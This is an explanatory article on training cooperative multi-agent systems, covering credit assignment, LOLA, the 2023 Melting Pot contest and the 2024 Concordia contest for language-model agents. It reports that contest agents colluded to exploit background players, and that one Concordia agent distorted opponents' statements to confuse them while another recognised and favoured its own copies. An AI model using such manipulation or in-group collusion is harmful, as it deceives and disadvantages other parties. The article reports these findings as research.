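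The result doesn't carry over to every task. In Yang and Liu's cloud-computing simulation, independent PPO did about as well as their method with two agents but scored −23.0 against −11.0 with five, despite training for 2.5 times as many episodes. Their comparison favours their own method, but Yu and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. With five players, independent PPO averaged 20.8 and the version with the better-informed critic 23.0. Noise slows learning but doesn't prevent it, and a fast simulator can often supply the extra episodes. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites the StarCraft findings in support of training language model agents on a shared signal.

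### Idle members of winning teams

Even without a motive to free-ride, agents trained on team reward can learn to do nothing. Suppose a team wins 60% of its episodes when one agent works and 50% when it idles, and the agent works in half of the episodes. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so the average reward is 0.55, which serves as the baseline. In half of the episodes in which the agent idles, the team wins anyway, and the update is 0.45 in favour of idling.

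The losses correct the error in the long run. An idle agent on a losing team receives −0.55, so idling earns −0.05 on average and working earns +0.05. But the agent has to detect this difference of 0.1 among updates roughly five times as large, which takes about 400 episodes by the same calculation as before. If the agent's work raises the chance of winning by only 1 percentage point, as it may in a large team, it takes about 40,000 episodes. With less training than that, whether the agent learns to work depends largely on chance.

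More training episodes don't help when an agent's first attempts harm the team. For example, a skilled teammate might win 90% of the time alone but only 80% when a beginner joins in and gets in the way. At that stage the team does better if the beginner idles, so training correctly reinforces idling. The beginner then stops practising and never becomes good enough to raise the win rate to 95%.

Difference rewards address the first of these problems. If the default action is to do nothing, an idle agent's difference reward is zero whether the team wins or loses. Difference rewards don't help the clumsy beginner, because its difference reward for joining in is negative. The beginner needs practice without a strong teammate, or an incentive to keep exploring.

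*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains language model agents without assigning credit to individual agents. It relies on comparing several teams' attempts at the same problem, so that behaviour common to winners and losers cancels out.

### Partners who learn too

Besides adding noise, teammates that are also learning change their policies while the agent is still learning to respond to the old ones. In a social dilemma, this can lead two selfish learners away from cooperation that would benefit both.

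The repeated test-suite dilemma shows how. Each repair costs its maker a net 1 and gives the teammate 2. Let the teammate make a repair in a share x of the rounds. The agent returns some of these favours: after a repair by the teammate, it makes one itself with probability k, and otherwise it makes none. Over a long game, their average rewards per round are

agent: V₁ = 2x − kx = (2 − k)x

teammate: V₂ = 2kx − x = (2k − 1)x.

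If the teammate always makes repairs (x = 1) and the agent always returns the favour (k = 1), each earns 1 per round. Suppose instead that they start at k = 0.6 and x = 0.5, and that each follows the gradient of its own reward. The teammate's gradient is 2k − 1 = 0.2, so it begins to make more repairs. The agent's gradient is −x = −0.5, so it returns fewer favours, because with x held fixed, each returned favour lowers its reward by 1 and brings no benefit. Soon k falls below 0.5. From then on the teammate does better by making fewer repairs, so x falls to zero and both end up earning nothing.

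Both learners calculate correctly. The agent's gradient measures the effect of changing k while the teammate's policy stays the same, and on that assumption generosity is a waste. But k also determines whether the teammate learns to make repairs, and the gradient leaves that out.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, put this effect into the learning rule, which they call LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters. A selfish teammate's next learning step will be

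Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is the size of its steps. Instead of maximising its return against the teammate's present policy, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA agent maximises its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is approximately

V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The agent can influence Δθ₂ through its own policy. Taking the gradient with respect to θ₁, and treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as fixed, as Foerster and colleagues do for simplicity, gives

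∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient of the agent's own reward. The correction is the product of how much the agent gains when the teammate's policy changes and how much the agent's own policy affects the direction of that change.

In the test-suite example, θ₁ is k and θ₂ is x. The agent gains 2 − k for each unit increase in x, and each unit increase in k raises the teammate's gradient by 2. The LOLA gradient is therefore −x + 2η(2 − k), where η is the teammate's learning rate. The second term is the agent's gain from the teammate's learning, and it is proportional to η. At k = 0.6, x = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 + 1.4 = 0.9, so the agent returns more favours instead of fewer. If the teammate learns slowly, with η = 0.1, the second term is only 0.28 and the gradient is −0.22, so the agent still returns fewer favours.

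Foerster and colleagues tested the rule on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its rewards are those of the test-suite dilemma minus 2, so each agent gets −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Pairs of ordinary learners defected almost all the time and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and most learned tit-for-tat, the strategy the conditional cooperator used in the earlier ten-round example.

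With LOLA, a selfish learner can raise its own reward by cooperating, but it doesn't become altruistic. Its objective contains only V₁, and it uses V₂ only to predict the teammate. If the teammate stops learning, η is zero and LOLA reduces to the ordinary selfish gradient. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners paired together, but the LOLA agent gained more.

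The rule also needs information that agents seldom have. The basic version needs direct access to the teammate's policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues tried replacing them with estimates in the Coin Game, in which an agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. LOLA agents with direct access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate the parameters about 60%. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false for both agents when two LOLA agents meet. The rule can also push a pair away from outcomes that should be stable.

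### Private conventions

A private convention can fail badly when an agent works with a stranger. Suppose two coding agents earn a point whenever they independently choose the same name for a shared file, and ten names would work equally well. A pair that trains together soon settles on one name and scores every time. Two agents from separately trained pairs will agree only one time in ten.

Hanabi has been the main test of this problem. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. Good players therefore agree on extra meanings for hints. For example, telling a player that a card is red might also mean that they should play it at once. Agents usually train by self-play, with copies of themselves, so they learn to give and interpret these hints together. Yu and colleagues' independent PPO agents, trained this way, averaged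 24.0 out of 25 in the two-player game.

An agent can score well with a copy of itself and still fail almost completely with a stranger. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) took Hanabi agents that scored about 24 in self-play and paired them with agents from other runs of the same training program, a test called cross-play. The average score fell below 3, even though the agents differed only in the random events of their training. Their hints carried meanings that the new partner had never learned.

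Hu and colleagues addressed this by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so that a convention such as "red means play" could no longer work. Cross-play scores rose considerably. Jha and colleagues take a similar precaution with language model agents by drawing new names for them in every episode. Shuffling removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, and an engineer has to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. It doesn't help, for instance, when agents have learned different but equally sensible ways to divide the work. Training with a variety of partners covers more cases, but only if the partners really differ. Agents from the same training program may have different conventions and still share habits that no outsider has.

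### Partners who defect

A policy that does well with cooperative teammates may have no defence against uncooperative ones. In the repeated test-suite dilemma, an agent that always makes repairs and one that plays tit-for-tat behave identically with a cooperative teammate, and each earns 1 per round. Because their rewards are equal, training with cooperative teammates doesn't favour tit-for-tat, even though it is the only one of the two that can defend itself.

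Agents may also get no practice at responding to a defector. In Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has five probabilities of cooperating, but two steady cooperators use only those for the opening round and for rounds after mutual cooperation. The other three stay roughly where they were when exploration ended. If they are at 0.5, the agent cooperates half the time with a teammate who always defects. Compared with mutual defection, the agent then loses 0.5 per round and the defector gains 1, which gives the defector the same reward as mutual cooperation would. A neural network may do worse, since it is likely to cooperate in situations it has never seen, and the defector then gains 2 per round.

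Adding defectors to the training helps only if the agent's objective rewards resisting them. Team reward doesn't, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agent's own reward does. Suppose an agent that maximises its own reward plays ten rounds with a conditional cooperator and ten with a defector. Always making repairs earns it 10 with the cooperator and −10 with the defector, never making any earns 2 and 0, and tit-for-tat earns 10 and −1, the highest total of the three. But if the agent also plays ten rounds with a teammate that always makes repairs, never making any earns another 20 and tit-for-tat only another 10, which brings their totals to 22 and 19.

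## How did the 2023 Melting Pot contest test cooperation, and what did it find?

The Melting Pot contest tested agents among defectors, conditional cooperators and groups with their own conventions. It ran from 25 August to 15 November 2023 on AIcrowd, an online platform for machine learning competitions, according to the *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules*. Trivedi and colleagues counted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The agents were small by today's standards, each running on one virtual processor with 3 GB of memory. Most teams started from the organisers' code for independent PPO agents.

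### Residents and visitors

For each of four games, a team submitted a set of one or more policies, called the focal population. The organisers filled some of the seats in each test scenario with players drawn from this population and the rest with background players.

A scenario is in resident mode if the focal players outnumber the background players. Resident mode tests whether the focal players keep cooperating with one another when a few unfamiliar players join them. In one such scenario of Clean Up, the river-and-orchard game from the earlier experiments, four focal players share the orchard with three bots that eat apples and never clean. The four have to do all the cleaning and still get enough of the apples.

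Visitor mode, in which the background players are the majority, tests whether an agent can adapt to a group's existing habits. For example, three focal players join four bots that spend most of their time cleaning and don't react if the visitors only eat. The total return is highest if the visitors leave the cleaning to the bots, so an agent that has learned to clean no matter what the others do does badly.

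*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains the need for both modes with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it, and they have to drive well in either case.

The way the organisers drew players also penalised a fixed division of labour. Suppose a team trains seven agents for Clean Up, and two become cleaners while five only pick apples. If the organisers draw four players at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of getting no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about one in four. Agents that can do both jobs and choose between them during the episode avoid this problem.

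### How the organisers built the background players

The organisers used reinforcement learning to train the background players, which they call bots. A designer decided how a bot should behave, then wrote a reward that would produce that behaviour. This was much easier than the entrants' task because the designer could reward any event the game software records, such as one player hitting another with a beam, while the entrants' agents had to learn from images and the game's own points.

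A single reward was sometimes not enough to train a bot's behaviour, as with the Clean Up bot that cleans only when others clean. In these cases the organisers used a method they call the puppet. They trained a neural network to carry out simple goals such as cleaning or eating, switching the goal at random moments and rewarding the network for following the current one. A short hand-written program then chose the goal during play. Agapiou and colleagues describe several versions of the Clean Up bot. The basic one cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning. A "suspicious" version requires three, and a "nice" version starts by cleaning and continues for at least 200 steps whatever the others do.

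The bots also had to work with agents that their designers had never seen. The organisers therefore trained them alongside extra bots that pursued the game's ordinary reward, since these were likely to resemble the entrants' agents. They then ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, some familiar to it and some not, and rejected any that didn't behave as intended. This was a reasonable check on bots that would meet other learned agents, but it showed little about how they would fare against a program written to exploit them.

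### Four games

In all four games, an agent sees only a small window of the map, mostly in front of it, and can communicate only through actions that other agents happen to see.

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players walk around collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player fires a beam at another, the two play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). Each player's move mixes cooperation and defection in proportion to the resources it carries. Players start with one of each colour, so a player that has picked up two greens has three greens and one red and cooperates with weight 0.75. If it meets a player with three reds and one green, it earns about 1.1 and the other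 earns about 3.6. Players can't see what others carry, but they can watch what others collect and choose whom to approach. Some of the bots always cooperate and some always defect. Others cooperate until players have defected on them once, twice or three times, and then defect for the rest of the episode.

Clean Up has seven players, who face the free-rider problem described earlier. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps, which they can use to punish free-riders or just to get rid of competitors for apples.

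Allelopathic Harvest combines free-riding with a disagreement about what to grow. Sixteen players share 348 berry plants in three colours, and they can replant unripe berries in another colour. A berry's chance of ripening at each step is 0.000005 × b, where b is the number of berries of its colour on the map. The game starts with 116 berries of each colour, so the chance is 0.058%. If all 348 were one colour, it would be three times as high. Half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green. Even players who prefer green do better with an all-red field than with an even mixture, because they get three times as many berries, which outweighs getting 1 point per berry instead of an average of 1.33. But each half would rather the field were its own preferred colour, and every player would rather eat while others replant.

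In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn points over time from walls they have painted in their own colour. Two hits from a beam destroy a wall for good or remove a player for the rest of the episode. If all players stay in their rooms, everyone earns points steadily. An invader may gain a neighbour's walls, but it leaves its own room undefended and can set off a wider conflict. The organisers included aggressive bots to test the focal agents' defences, and bots that do nothing, which are easy to remove so that their territory can be taken.

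### The score

The contest score for a scenario is the focal per-capita return. With m focal players, it is

focal per-capita return = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m,

where R₁ to R_m are the focal players' expected returns, which the organisers estimated by averaging over repeated episodes. To make games with different point scales comparable, the organisers rescaled the result:

normalised score = (return − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline).

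An entry that matches the best baseline scores 1.0. If the worst baseline earns 10 points and the best earns 50, an entry that earns 60 scores 1.25.

The baselines came from Agapiou and colleagues' technical report and included three reinforcement learning algorithms, a player that acts at random, and "exploiters", which are selfish agents trained directly on a test scenario. The researchers intended the exploiters as a rough upper limit, but in the Clean Up scenario with three free-riders, the exploiter did no better than random play. They also say they didn't tune the algorithms carefully. A score above 1.0 therefore shows that an entry beat some reasonable standard methods, but it may still be far from the best possible play.

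Agapiou and colleagues had also trained versions of the algorithms on team reward, averaged over the players. Across all the games, these agents scored lower than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues had found the same in 2021, although background players usually scored higher alongside their reward-sharing agents. They attributed the agents' low scores to difficult credit assignment and a lack of practice with defectors, both described above. In Clean Up, however, only the agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random, so a team entering the contest had some reason to try shared reward there.

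### Three rounds of testing

In the development phase, teams could study the code of the public scenarios and submit two entries a day. The organisers then created 51 new scenarios. For ten days, teams received scores on 12 of these, three from each game, and could still change their agents. For the final ranking, each team chose up to three of its existing submissions, and the best one counted.

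| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The 95% confidence intervals of the top 12 teams hardly overlapped. The ranking also stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of the runs and averaged the rest, although the teams' scores were then much closer.

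The "held-out" scenarios in the final test were partly familiar to the teams. Teams had already received scores on nearly a quarter of them, though without access to the background players' code. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the new scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended. The new scenarios varied features such as the number of focal players and the mix of bots, but they used the same games and bots from the same training process.

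### A winner written by hand

The winning entry, from a team called Marlshmallows, was a set of hand-written rules, with a separate program for each game and no trained network. The members of Marlshmallows and four other top-six teams describe their methods in detail in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*.

In Clean Up, the Marlshmallows agents first walk to the west wall and stand side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners, and the others pick apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). It returns after seeing no apples for three steps.

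The line lets the agents recognise one another without messages, because a stranger is unlikely to walk to the wall and stand there. Some background players clean when others clean, and the rule about other players in the water uses this, so the focal cleaners can get them started and then leave. Trivedi and colleagues describe an episode in which the focal agents got the background players cleaning and then switched to eating apples full time.

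In Territory: Rooms, the agents start with a fixed sequence of turns and shots of paint, and treat any neighbour that doesn't perform it as a background player. They then attack the background players they can reach, but stay out of range until the opponent has just fired and cannot yet fire again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, they take green resources only when they see no red ones, so they mostly defect, even against one another. In Allelopathic Harvest, they eat ripe berries and turn unripe ones red, and they shoot at players whose colour shows they have been planting green berries.

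Trivedi and colleagues attribute this approach's success to repeated refinement. The programmers could watch an episode, find the mistake and change the rule that caused it. The games' rules were also easy for a person to understand, and the organisers think trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated games.

The team monkey_king also wrote rules by hand. Its agents formed a line in Clean Up too, and divided the work according to their number. With four or more, one always cleaned, one cleaned when necessary and the rest ate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, they tried to cooperate at first and switched to defecting only after repeated defections by others, with the limit set at five.

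### The entries that learned

The team rookie treated its agents as a cooperative group by adding up their rewards. To divide the credit among them, it used a value decomposition network, which estimates the group's return as the sum of one estimate per agent. It combined this with hand-written strategies. In Territory: Rooms, for example, its agents first painted only the middle of the wall on each side so that they could recognise one another. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents did poorly because the team had confused red with blue when reading the images and noticed only on the last day of the contest.

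Tess-v1 relied on reward shaping, which gives agents extra rewards for useful intermediate steps. In Clean Up, whenever any agent ate an apple, the agents that had cleaned during the previous ten steps also received a reward. This shortened the delay between cleaning and its benefit and taught agents where cleaning did the most good. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team rewarded agents for planting red and for eliminating players that planted anything else. Training the agents only with one another didn't work, because soon they all planted red and forgot the value of attacking players that didn't. The team solved this by adding players that acted at random, so the agents kept practicing against players that planted other colors.

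MeltingTeam used standard policy gradient algorithms and adapted the rewards to each game. In Clean Up, it trained each agent on the average reward of all agents, plus a bonus for removing pollution, which was smaller than the reward for an apple. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, it replaced the payoffs with 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for every other outcome, which removed the incentive to defect during training. The team thought the ideal strategy was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against background players, but it couldn't get agents to use images to tell the two apart. It trained agents to cooperate because cooperation scored better on average than pure defection.

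Three of the five entries used other agents' rewards in training. Rookie trained on the sum of the agents' rewards, MeltingTeam trained on the average in Clean Up, and Tess-v1 rewarded its cleaners when others ate. None of the three trained its agents only on others' rewards. MeltingTeam's agents all shared one policy in Clean Up, so they averaged rewards with their own copies and got no practice at helping unfamiliar agents. None of the teams reported how its agents would have scored without the shared rewards, so the contest results don't show how much the sharing helped.

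All five entries became aggressive in Territory: Rooms, although the game has a simple peaceful solution. Tess-v1 gave 1 point for eliminating a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. MeltingTeam struggled most to get its agents to leave their own rooms. It first trained a single agent among idle players to break through walls and claim everything it could reach, then trained two active agents together so they would learn to fight. Even monkey_king's agents, which at first only defended themselves, began to invade neglected rooms after 200 steps.

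Trivedi and colleagues also report that one of the methods that beat the best baseline combined reinforcement learning with imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded behaviour. They don't explain how the combination worked.

### Results by game

The two highest-ranked teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. They could still rank highest because the contest averaged scores over all games. The organisers later wrote that ranking teams game by game would have prevented this.

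Trivedi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of eight teams to estimate each team's ability in each game and in four kinds of demand, such as playing as a visitor or defending against attack. The winning entry had very good estimates as a visitor and in defence, but the worst estimate in the Prisoner's Dilemma game. That fits its preference for red resources, which stand for defection. Two copies that defect against each other earn 1 each instead of 3, and defection also provokes the retaliating bots. All eight teams had low estimates in the Prisoner's Dilemma game and in Allelopathic Harvest. The best team in Allelopathic Harvest ranked low overall. Abilities in Clean Up varied widely.

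These profiles contain information that the overall scores don't. When Trivedi and colleagues held back a tenth of the results, a team's profile predicted them better than its average score did for seven of the eight teams, and equally well for the eighth. But each profile is based on only 51 scenario results, so small differences between two teams' abilities mean little.

Videos showed that focal agents often cooperated with one another at the expense of background players. In one Territory: Rooms episode, two focal agents killed the only background player and then divided the territory. High-scoring teams often left the background players with low returns, especially when the focal agents followed hand-written rules. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, because an agent that trains only with its own population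 never meets outsiders it could learn to treat differently. They hadn't allowed for programmers who knew from the contest rules that only the focal players' points counted and would exploit the difference themselves.

### What the organisers concluded

Trivedi and colleagues concluded that the success of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) showed significant progress on cooperation with unfamiliar partners, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Several learned entries beat the best baseline, but the baselines were lightly tuned and a program without learning came first. The three learned entries whose teams described their methods also used hand-designed rewards or strategies for each of the four games. The contest showed that engineers who know a game well can produce agents that score better among new players, but it provides less evidence that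 any one learning method had become better at cooperation in general.

The organisers said that Melting Pot remained unsolved, with room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios. For future contests, they recommended more varied scenarios and several measures of social welfare, so that a team could no longer win by raising its own agents' returns at the others' expense. They planned to publish the 51 held-out scenarios, which would give researchers more tests but also allow later agents to train on them.

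Researchers still use the Melting Pot games to compare training objectives. Xu and colleagues did so with Clean Up in 2026, but they tested each agent only with the group it had trained in.

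## How did the 2024 Concordia contest test language model agents, and what did it find?

In the 2024 Concordia contest, each team submitted a single agent that had to play a person in several kinds of story, with characters and settings the team had never seen. The Melting Pot entrants, by contrast, knew all four games in advance and could write a separate program for each. CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from a research centre at MIT, describes the task as role-playing people who need to cooperate in groups that include strangers. The stories run on Concordia, open-source software that uses language models to create a world out of text. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* compares these worlds to tabletop role-playing games.

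### One episode, step by step

A program called the Game Master runs each episode, describing the scene and determining what happens, like the person in charge of a tabletop game. For example, an agent might play a worker whose colleagues are considering a strike.

1. The Game Master sends the agent a description of what the worker can see and hear, for example that the boss has cut wages and a colleague wants everyone to walk out.
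2. The agent's scaffold stores this text in memory, retrieves any earlier memories that matter and assembles a prompt for the language model.
3. The language model answers in ordinary sentences. The worker might promise to join the strike, ask what the others plan to do or go back to work.
4. The Game Master treats each answer as an attempt. It decides what happens as a result and sends every player a new description.
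5. The cycle repeats until the story ends. A scoring component, which also uses a language model, then converts the outcome into points for each player, under rules that differ from one kind of story to another.

Unlike Melting Pot agents, Concordia agents can make promises, offer reasons, threaten to end a friendship, and say one thing but do another. The drawback of this freedom is that the results depend on how well a language model interprets what the agents write.

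Smith and colleagues also gave every character a life history, with memories, personality traits and a social position. Entrants couldn't know which character their agent would play, so they had to design a way of making decisions that would suit many different characters.

### Five kinds of story

The contest used five substrates. Before it began, the organisers labelled each substrate with the abilities they expected it to require.

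| Substrate | What players can gain together | What pulls them apart | Abilities the organisers expected it to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | An evening in the same pub as their friends | Each has a favourite pub | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | A sale that benefits buyer and seller | Each wants a better price | Negotiation, calculation |
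| Labour dispute | Higher wages | Strikers lose their pay while others keep working | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State formation | Two villages' joint defence against raiders | Villagers on each side make their own demands | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Reality show | Good results in a series of small games | A player can often gain by letting the others down | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

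In the pub story, some pubs close unexpectedly, so friends have to share what they know as well as agree on a choice. In the village story, the agent plays an elder who has to negotiate an agreement with another village while persuading influential people at home to accept it. Both villages then have to do what they promised. In the reality show, players alternate between talking and choosing moves in games that include the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does.

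The labour dispute shows why talking matters. Each day, workers choose whether to strike or earn their wages, and the boss gives in only if enough of them strike. In an invented example, there are five workers and five days, the daily wage is 2, and the boss doubles it for everyone starting the day after at least four of them strike.

If nobody strikes, each worker earns 10. If four strike on the first day, each of them earns nothing that day and 4 on each of the other four days, for a total of 16, while the fifth worker earns 18. If only three strike and then give up, they earn 8 each and the other two earn 10 each.

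A selfish worker gains from striking on the first day only when exactly three of the other four strike, because its own decision then determines whether the strike succeeds, and it earns 16 instead of 10. In every other case, it earns 2 less by striking. It should therefore strike if it thinks the chance that its decision matters is above one in four. This means it benefits from finding out what colleagues intend to do and winning over the undecided. An agent can also promise to strike and then go to work, which earns it the most if the strike succeeds without it. But the story lasts several days, so colleagues may remember the broken promise.

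In resident mode, the copies of an agent can often bring about the strike themselves, but in visitor mode they have to persuade the organisers' characters or adapt to what those characters are already doing.

### One small model for every team

Every agent in the official tests used the same language model, Gemma 2 9B. Google released it in 2024, and it has 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as

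π(o) = LLM(f(o)),

where o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffold and LLM is the language model. The teams supplied only f, which could call the model several times before choosing an action. Besides writing prompts, a scaffold could keep records, do arithmetic or rule out certain actions. The rules limited the number of calls per step and the length of the text in each call.

The organisers required every entry to use the same model, Gemma 2, so that wealthier teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. This also meant that differences between entries came from their designs, and it let the organisers predict the cost of running the tests. They chose Gemma 2 because it performed best for its price among the models they considered, which included versions of Llama and Mistral. The drawback is that the contest only tested what scaffolds can do for one small model.

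Conditions were less equal than the rule suggests. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that contestants received $33,000 in computing support, yet 14 of the 20 teams that answered a post-contest survey felt constrained by a lack of computing resources. Teams also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which made earlier scores a poor guide to later ones.

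### Hidden scenarios and hidden partners

From mid-September to mid-November 2024, teams could submit an agent once a day and receive an automatic score on public scenarios. The contest had 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts. For the final evaluation, 25 teams submitted an agent.

That evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, but kept the same five substrates. A team could therefore prepare for strikes and haggling in general, but not for the particular workers or merchants its agent would meet. It tested whether an agent could handle a new version of a familiar problem, which is easier than handling a new kind of problem.

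The organisers modelled the background characters on common patterns of human behaviour, including naive altruists, conditional cooperators, and people who stubbornly follow one course of action. During development, all the background populations offered opportunities to cooperate. For the final evaluation, Smith and colleagues added some populations that didn't, to see whether agents would notice and protect themselves. An agent designed to rely on friendly partners was likely to lose points with these populations.

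After the 14 scenarios, the five highest-ranked entries and one of the organisers' agents played one another to decide the final order. This was the only stage in which an entrant's agent had to work with other teams' agents.

### What the scores showed

Smith and colleagues describe an ideal score that depends on the proportion of players in a scenario who cooperate with one another. The contest itself, like Melting Pot, scored agents by their own returns. The organisers converted these into Elo ratings, a system from chess that ranks players by whom they beat, because points from different scenarios weren't comparable. To measure the general level of play, they also rescaled each return:

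normalised score = (return − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

A score of 1.0 in the Concordia contest is the theoretical maximum, whereas in Melting Pot it meant only that an entry matched the best baseline. The average score over all agents and scenarios was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. The average was above 0.5 in several scenarios and almost 0.9 in one.

The 0.426 doesn't mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time, and the shortfall may not be entirely their fault. For example, even a perfect agent may be unable to raise wages if most of the other workers stubbornly refuse to strike.

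Comparing each agent with another agent in the same scenarios avoids this problem. The organisers used their own ready-made agent, called the rational agent, as a baseline. The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 15 submissions that did better than the best ready-made agent. But when Smith and colleagues allowed for chance and the difficulty of each scenario, only five agents were significantly better than the rational agent. Most of the others were about as good, and some were significantly worse. So for most teams, there is no clear evidence that their scaffold made the model better at these games than the organisers' scaffold did.

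### The abilities that agents lacked

Smith and colleagues used the labels in the table to test which demands lowered the scores. In their statistical model, each of five demands reduced the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. They had chosen the labels before seeing any entries, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit the results. They see the pattern as a sign that the contest measured the abilities they intended.

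The evidence for each separate ability is weaker because there are eight labels but only five substrates, and the labels overlap. Convention following applies only to the reality show, and coordination only to the pub story, where it always appears with hidden information and social networks. Persuasion applies to every substrate except haggling. If each scenario had the same labels as its substrate, we can't tell from the scores whether agents were bad at persuasion or did better at haggling for some other reason. How much of a low score is attributed to each label then depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

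A second analysis estimated a profile of abilities for each agent, as the organisers of the Melting Pot contest had done. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring ones were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The profiles predicted some agents' scores fairly well in tests the researchers had held back. For other agents, the predictions were worse than guessing the agent's average score, and the researchers left agents with poorly predicted scores out of the profiles.

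The researchers also had a language model read records of the episodes, summarise each agent's behaviour and rate it from 1 to 5 on ten traits, such as fairness, empathy and consistency. Agents with better ratings tended to have higher returns. Common failures included losing track of the task, acting selfishly and drifting from a goal.

One published extract shows that such summaries can present a polite deal as good cooperation even when one side would have done better to walk away. In a haggling episode, an agent played Maeve, a merchant selling bruised apples. She told the buyer that she had paid two coins for each apple, offered them at one and a half and soon came down to one and a quarter. The summary praises her flexibility and cooperative intent and calls the result a pragmatic agreement. But if Maeve told the truth about what she had paid, she was selling at a loss.

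### How the leading agents worked

The winning agent came from Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University. In the report by Smith and colleagues, he says the agent looks for common ground between the other players while considering its own expected profit. In the village story, it might look for a defence plan that both villages already want before discussing who pays.

The runner-up, by Avinaash Anand K, first uses its few observations to build a description of the world and the other characters. It then asks the model to reason about this description as a trusted adviser who knows game theory and remembers that people don't always act rationally. Finally, it combines everything to choose an action.

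Hyeonggeun Yun's third-placed agent uses loss aversion, the idea from behavioural economics that people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. The agent gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chooses the one with the smallest expected loss.

Of the other two finalists, one considers each character's personality and state of mind, then applies a cautious strategy that it adapts to the scenario. The other, MegaMind, contains several personalities and uses what has happened so far to select the one that seems best suited to the people it is dealing with.

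Most of these designs try to predict what other players will do, and none of the five teams describes an agent whose main aim is to raise other players' returns. Some other entrants gave their agents an explicit concern for others. One added an empathy module, and another tried to limit its agent's worst possible loss while maximizing the others' gains. Other designs were less friendly. One agent repeated its opponents' statements in altered form to confuse their reasoning, and another tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, much as the Marlshmallows agents had done by standing in a line.

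These descriptions come from the entrants, and they don't show which part of a design was responsible for its score. Finding that out would require removing the parts one at a time and running the scenarios again. In the survey, teams that had tried other core ideas before settling on one finished 10th on average, compared with 22nd for teams that hadn't. Programming skill was closely associated with a better rank, while machine learning skill had almost no association with rank. Only 20 teams rated their own skills, so these figures are suggestive at best.

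### Why the scores may understate what agents can do

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues say the teams may have overfitted their agents, tuning them too closely to the public scenarios. If so, the low average partly reflects how the teams prepared rather than the limits of language models. But the final scenarios also included less cooperative partners, so scores might have fallen even without overfitting.

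The language model, Gemma 2 9B, caused many of the problems. It sometimes produced text unrelated to the situation, which the organisers say limited what they could learn about cooperation. Participants said the model's behaviour was their hardest problem, especially because an agent's actions often didn't match what it had just said. An agent that agrees to meet at one pub and then goes to another fails to cooperate, but the cause may be a lapse of memory or attention rather than a bad strategy or a selfish aim.

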